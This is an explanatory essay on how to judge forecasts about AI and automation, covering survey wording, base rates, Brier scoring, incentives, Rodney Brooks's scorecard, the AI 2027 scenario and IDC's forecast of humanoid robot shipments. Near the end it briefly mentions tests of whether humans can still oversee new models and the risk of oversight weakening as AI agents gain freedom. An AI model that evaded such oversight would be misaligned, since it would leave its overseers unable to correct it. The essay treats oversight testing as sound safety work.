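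The AP-NORC question about the speed of AI doesn't measure readiness, and people had different things in mind when they answered it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated by the lack of regulation, and Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to driverless trucks and also mentions *The Terminator*. How anxious people are doesn't show how good their country's laws are. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That is closer to a judgment about readiness, but few respondents can have known what the government had done, and part of it has been secret since August.

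Worry can lead to readiness if politicians respond to it. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with similar support in both parties. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a candidate may gain little by promising to do so. To measure readiness, pollsters would have to ask people like Theusch how long they could live on their savings and whether anyone has offered to train them for another job.

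## How can a reader judge a new claim of this kind?

A reader can learn a lot about whether to believe a claim that machines will replace us by taking five steps in order. The first is to restate the claim as a forecast that could turn out wrong. The second is to work out whether it concerns what machines can do, where people use them, or who loses work. The third is to look up how often similar claims have come true and how accurate the speaker's past forecasts were. The fourth is to check what the speaker stands to gain, and the fifth is to ask what evidence would change the speaker's mind. Warnings need different treatment, because people may act on a good one and prevent what it predicts.

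### Restate the claim as a forecast

A forecast can be checked if it has a date and a test clear enough that people who disagree about it would accept the same verdict. "Robots will soon replace workers" can never be proved wrong, because "soon" sets no deadline. A good example of a checkable forecast is *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks whether a robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for less than $20,000. The 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. The question specifies a date, a price and an ability, but not how well the robot must do the tasks, so a "yes" in 2029 might not mean that anyone has a useful robot.

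Small changes in the wording of a survey question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. In the survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted in 2023, the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of overtaking humans at "every task" by 2047, but at "every occupation" only by 2116. Even the dates for a 10% chance, 2027 and 2037, were ten years apart. A journalist could therefore have cited the same survey to report that experts expected machines to overtake us in 24 years or in 93. Different respondents answered the two questions, and those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them of the obstacles. The survey is now dated, but the gap is a good reason to check how a question was worded before relying on the answer.

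Even careful pollsters make mistakes in how they word questions and report answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, described three scenarios for AI in 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique posted on a discussion forum, argued that even the "slow" scenario came close to AGI, so skeptics had no option that fit their view. The institute had also asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario, then reported the answers as probabilities. The two are different, because someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and 77% will not gives "rapid" almost no chance of winning the vote. The institute has since corrected its wording.

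### Capability, deployment or displacement

The verb usually shows whether a claim is about what AI can do, whether it is used, or how it affects jobs. For example, AI "can draft" contracts, law firms "use" it to draft them, or they "employ" fewer lawyers because of it. Evidence for one kind of claim is only partial evidence for the next. Suppose there is an 80% chance that robots will be able to do most warehouse work by 2035, a 50% chance that warehouses will buy them widely if they can, and a 50% chance that warehouse employment will fall if they do. The chance of all three is 20%, but a company demonstrating its robot could truthfully advertise the 80% chance of the first.

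On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, forecasters address displacement directly by predicting how American employment in that occupation in 2027, 2030 and 2035 will differ from its 2025 level. One of them, Yann Rivière, notes a limit that capability forecasts leave out: "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots."

### Look up the base rate

A base rate is how often similar claims have come true. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the base rate for AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were made in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs and those whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time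 to save them from dying.

Twenty years is a convenient distance for a prediction because it is near enough to interest an audience and too far off for anyone to check soon. But people who expect AI in twenty years are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in two hundred, so published predictions may exaggerate the field's optimism. The study is most useful as a reason to doubt a date that an impressive person gives without supporting data. A date supported by a measured trend should be judged separately.

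The record is worse for driverless cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty forecasts that executives and others had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judges that none came true. A simple rule for estimating from a run of failures is to add one success and one failure to the count, which gives the next similar forecast a 1 in 20 chance of coming true. That estimate is probably too low, because the eighteen forecasts all came from the same wave of enthusiasm and so were not independent, and because Brooks does not count taxis that rely on remote human help.

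### Score the speaker's record

If a speaker has given probabilities, a reader can grade them with the Brier score, a standard measure that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't |
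|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 and has told us nothing. Because the score squares each error, confident mistakes raise it sharply, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while one who says 100% to sound impressive will average 0.30.

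In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal result it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores on that question were 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. One question proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Judging a forecaster's record takes dozens of questions, and two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same ones, because anyone can get a good score by predicting near-certain events.

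Many public forecasting records don't include probabilities that a reader could score. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, graded its own 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing those results is more candid than most commentary, but a full-hit rate of 48% could be very good or poor depending on how surprising the predictions were.

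### What the newest surveys say

The most useful recent survey is the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because it repeatedly questions the same people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that this makes it easier to tell a real change of mind from noise. In the panel's April and May 2026 wave, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this for no more than five times the cost of human labor, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

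In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The difference between the experts' 2050 and Grace's 2047 for "every task" means little, because the definitions differ and the new one leaves out physical work.

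These dates are much later than those the heads of AI companies give. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of such warnings. But AI has already progressed faster than some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. In the 2025 paper, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

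The panel also underestimated how fast METR's time horizons would grow. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and gave even odds that this 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Within three weeks of the survey's start, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. By November the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, was about 40 hours. The 80% horizon has usually been between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, which suggests it was roughly 7 to 10 hours by then, around the level the experts expected in 2030.

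This is a reason to move the panel's date for AGI somewhat earlier, but not to next year. The surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while the panel's definition covers every kind of office work. Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated progress. Respondents to a separate survey expected the best score on a well-known programming test to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

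### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Few public figures have made predictions that are so easy to check. Most of them give a "no earlier than" year, and he has done well on these. For example, he predicted that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, which was fairly bold in 2018. Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026.

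A correct prediction of the form "no earlier than 2028" can mean little, though, because it is right whether the thing happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he describes himself as having been far too optimistic. In his August 2026 review, he writes that he expects to check off two predictions about people on Mars "as having been not wrong".

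His most interesting prediction was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that by the start of 2025, eight years early, Waymo had something in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He grades the prediction as "hemming and hawing" rather than a plain miss, a category he uses when the achievement looks like the one he doubted but isn't what companies had promised. His reason is that remote staff help the cars. Yet he agreed to count services with remote help when he graded his prediction about fifty cities, and by that standard this one failed.

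He is also generous in scoring his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would arrive between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as a hit, but they are deep learning, and he describes them earlier in his own scorecard as the same kind of network with many more layers. He may be too hard on himself about his prediction that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025. He marks it down because language models have no lasting memory of their own, but by then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations.

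In August 2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates had passed. Six were "no earlier than" predictions and look safe. The seventh was that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. He first says events had guaranteed that this prediction would be correct, but a few paragraphs later he says, correctly, that he was too optimistic.

Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his real Brier score. If he had been 90% sure of the six safe predictions and of the one about San Francisco, the six hits would score 0.01 each and the miss 0.81, for an average of 0.12. That is better than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time, and the one miss accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. His record is a good reason to listen to him about how slowly companies deploy machines, but it gives him less authority about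 what software will be able to do.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, errs in the other direction. It tells a detailed story in which AI takes over programming at a leading laboratory early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story moved somewhat faster than the authors' median forecasts, so if superintelligence arrives after 2027, that wouldn't refute their forecasts as clearly as the title suggests.

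In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared actual progress on each measure with the scenario and put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted. The scenario had the best model scoring 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall figure to 75% or 84%, but the group chose the less flattering method. It also admitted that a graph it had shared at publication contained an error. Progress in time horizons ran at 66% of the pace predicted in the original graph and 104% of the pace in the corrected version.

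A second grading in August looked better, at 70% to 90%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the authors had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which they had predicted badly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also lists clear misses. The story has China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the survey the authors had chosen to track public attention to AI showed no increase.

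At the end of 2026, one measure appears to be well behind the story and another roughly matches it. In February the authors wrote that if progress kept pace with the story, the 80% time horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. If the true figure is 7 to 10 hours, it is about four doublings short, which is more than a year of progress even at the recent fast rate. The story also has AI making AI research about 1.9 times as fast by then, which is roughly consistent with METR's October assessment that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic.

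Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. He forecasts when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. During 2025 he and his colleagues pushed their dates back, toward those of FutureSearch (2026), a rival group that had expected slower progress. Then in April 2026 he brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). People who follow the evidence should sometimes reverse direction, but anyone quoting him needs to say which month's forecast they mean.

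Since August the forecast has been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which makes it harder to score later. A month after that change, the heads of the leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown. If the date passes uneventfully, critics will say the forecast was wrong, and defenders will reply that its condition wasn't met.

### Check incentives

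A forecaster's financial incentive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, particularly the parts that only the forecaster can see, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. Forecasters with nothing to sell also make mistakes, as the superforecasters did about the mathematics olympiad. A reader can also ask what the forecaster would lose by being wrong. A company that announces a million robots a year by 2030 may raise money on the announcement today, and few investors will ask for it back if the company misses its target. Skeptics have interests too, and Brooks's robot company republished his scorecard on its website.

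Grading can also be biased. Brooks, *AI 2027* and the *State of AI Report* all grade their own predictions, and all had to make judgment calls. Readers can correct for this when the original wording is public and unchanged, as it is in Brooks's tables.

### Ask what would change the speaker's mind

The best question to ask someone making a confident forecast is what they would expect to see if they were wrong, because a forecast that fits every outcome isn't worth much. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, states in advance what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that models with public code would fade away.

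METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a more systematic version, a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how AI would affect society if certain hypothetical evidence about AI research turned up. Answers like these show whether people disagree about what will happen or about what it would mean.

How much a reader updates on new evidence should depend on how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A test then produces a result that had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The result is twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds double to 2 to 4, or 33%. Seeing a robot dance should barely change anyone's estimate of whether robots are about to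 become useful, because we would expect to see dancing robots either way.

### A worked example: 750,000 humanoids a year

The research firm IDC expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to exceed 750,000 by 2030, as Sellers reported in October 2026. A reader can check this claim if it is restated as a prediction that IDC's own count for calendar year 2030, using its current definition, will be above 750,000. Fixing the definition matters because IDC expects wheeled models to grow fastest (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026), so it could be right about the number even if Brooks is right that successful "humanoids" will have wheels instead of legs.

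The claim is about how many robots will ship, not how many will be put to work or how many workers they will replace. In the first half of 2026, about 30% of humanoids went into real-world work. At that share, 750,000 shipments would put 225,000 robots to work in 2030. If each did the whole job of one American laborer or mover, they would cover about 3% of the seven million jobs in that occupation.

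IDC counted about 18,500 humanoid robots in 2025. To reach 750,000 in five years, that number would have to multiply by 40.5, or by 2.1 every year. Doubling every year would give 592,000.

| Year | Shipments needed to stay on the path to 750,000 |
|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 18,500 |
| 2026 | 39,000 |
| 2027 | 81,000 |
| 2028 | 171,000 |
| 2029 | 358,000 |
| 2030 | 750,000 |

Humanoid shipments in 2026 are ahead of this path, with nearly 25,000 in six months. But few complicated machines have kept up such growth. SpaceX has increased its Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year since 2018, which Brooks calls a very high rate for any complex technology. At that rate, humanoid shipments would reach only about 93,000 in 2030. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found faster cases, mostly in wartime. American tank production grew 4.5-fold a year in the Second World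 War and Soviet tank production 1.9-fold. Output of four-legged robots, the closest peacetime comparison, has been growing 2.3-fold a year and reached about 81,000 in 2025.

A shortage of parts probably wouldn't prevent it. Humanoid robots need precision gears at their joints, and Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year if no one else bought any. They expect suppliers to at least quadruple output by 2030.

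Market forecasters have repeatedly set their humanoid robot forecasts too low or had to raise them. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2025) forecast 1,000 shipments for 2025, too low by a factor of about 18. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024), published in July of that year, forecast 38,000 for 2030, but the industry has almost certainly passed that number in 2026. Morgan Stanley doubled its January forecast of 14,000 for China in 2026 and then raised it again, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC itself forecast 510,000 for 2030 in April, then raised that by nearly half within six months. Forecasts that rise this quickly mostly track the latest sales figures, so they would probably fall as quickly after a bad year. Other forecasts for 2030 are lower than IDC's. Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000, as TechRepublic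 reports, and Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, which makes nearly all humanoids and buys most of them.

IDC sells research and advice to companies that make and buy robots, so it benefits from a booming market. It also has a reputation to protect, but few customers look up five-year-old forecasts. Its April article lists what growth will depend on, such as better hardware and leasing, but gives no result that would count against the forecast, so readers have to choose one themselves.

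The share of humanoid robots doing real work in 2027 would be a better test of the forecast than total shipments. Laboratories, schools and exhibitions took about 17,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026. If they could eventually absorb 100,000 a year, the other 650,000 of the forecast 750,000 would have to do real work, compared with about 15,000 a year now, a 43-fold increase. The forecast therefore depends on robots becoming much more useful, which Brooks doubts. If shipments pass 81,000 in 2027, the forecast will look likely if more than half of the robots go to work, but the market may be close to its limit if 70% still go to classrooms and stage shows.

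For now, a chance of about one in three that IDC is right seems reasonable. Sales have repeatedly beaten forecasts, but no one has yet shown that humanoids can do enough paid work to keep sales doubling. The squared error of that estimate will be 0.44 if IDC turns out to be right and 0.11 if it doesn't.

### Why warnings are different

Suppose a town faces a 5% chance over the next decade of a flood that would do $1 billion of damage, and a $20 million levee would halve that chance. The levee would save an expected $25 million, so the town should build it even though there will probably be no flood. If no flood comes, the engineer who gave the warning wasn't wrong. Her Brier score would be 0.0025, and a rival who put the chance at 0.1% would score almost zero, so one decade's scores would hardly help us judge between them.

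By the same arithmetic, a large enough imaginary loss would justify any expense. Anyone who gives a warning therefore also has to show that the proposed action would reduce the danger, and count the harm it might do.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 researchers flew instruments into it and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that year and later phased out nearly all production of the gases. The ozone layer is now recovering slowly. Because governments acted, a reader can't judge the warning by the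 outcome alone. Scientists also measured the chlorine as it rose and later fell, and simulations by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) suggest that without controls two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) also warned of a disaster that didn't come. Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed a few million people in that decade, and food production grew faster than population. His defenders can't credit his warning with preventing the disaster, because he had said that no program started then could prevent it. The work that did most to prevent it had begun before he wrote. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because of high-yielding varieties that plant breeders had been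 working on since the 1940s. Acting on such fears also did harm, as when the Indian government sterilized about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under pressure or by force.

Both warnings came from qualified scientists, and neither disaster happened. But only Molina and Rowland described a process that other people could measure at each stage, long before the worst of the damage. Some warnings about AI can meet the same standard. The UK AI Security Institute repeatedly tests whether people can still oversee new models, which helps track one danger as the chlorine measurements helped track the threat to ozone. If developers change their methods, the test results improve and no disaster follows, the people who gave the warning will have a good claim to some of the credit. If oversight keeps weakening for ten years while AI agents gain much more freedom and do no serious harm,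 that will count against them.
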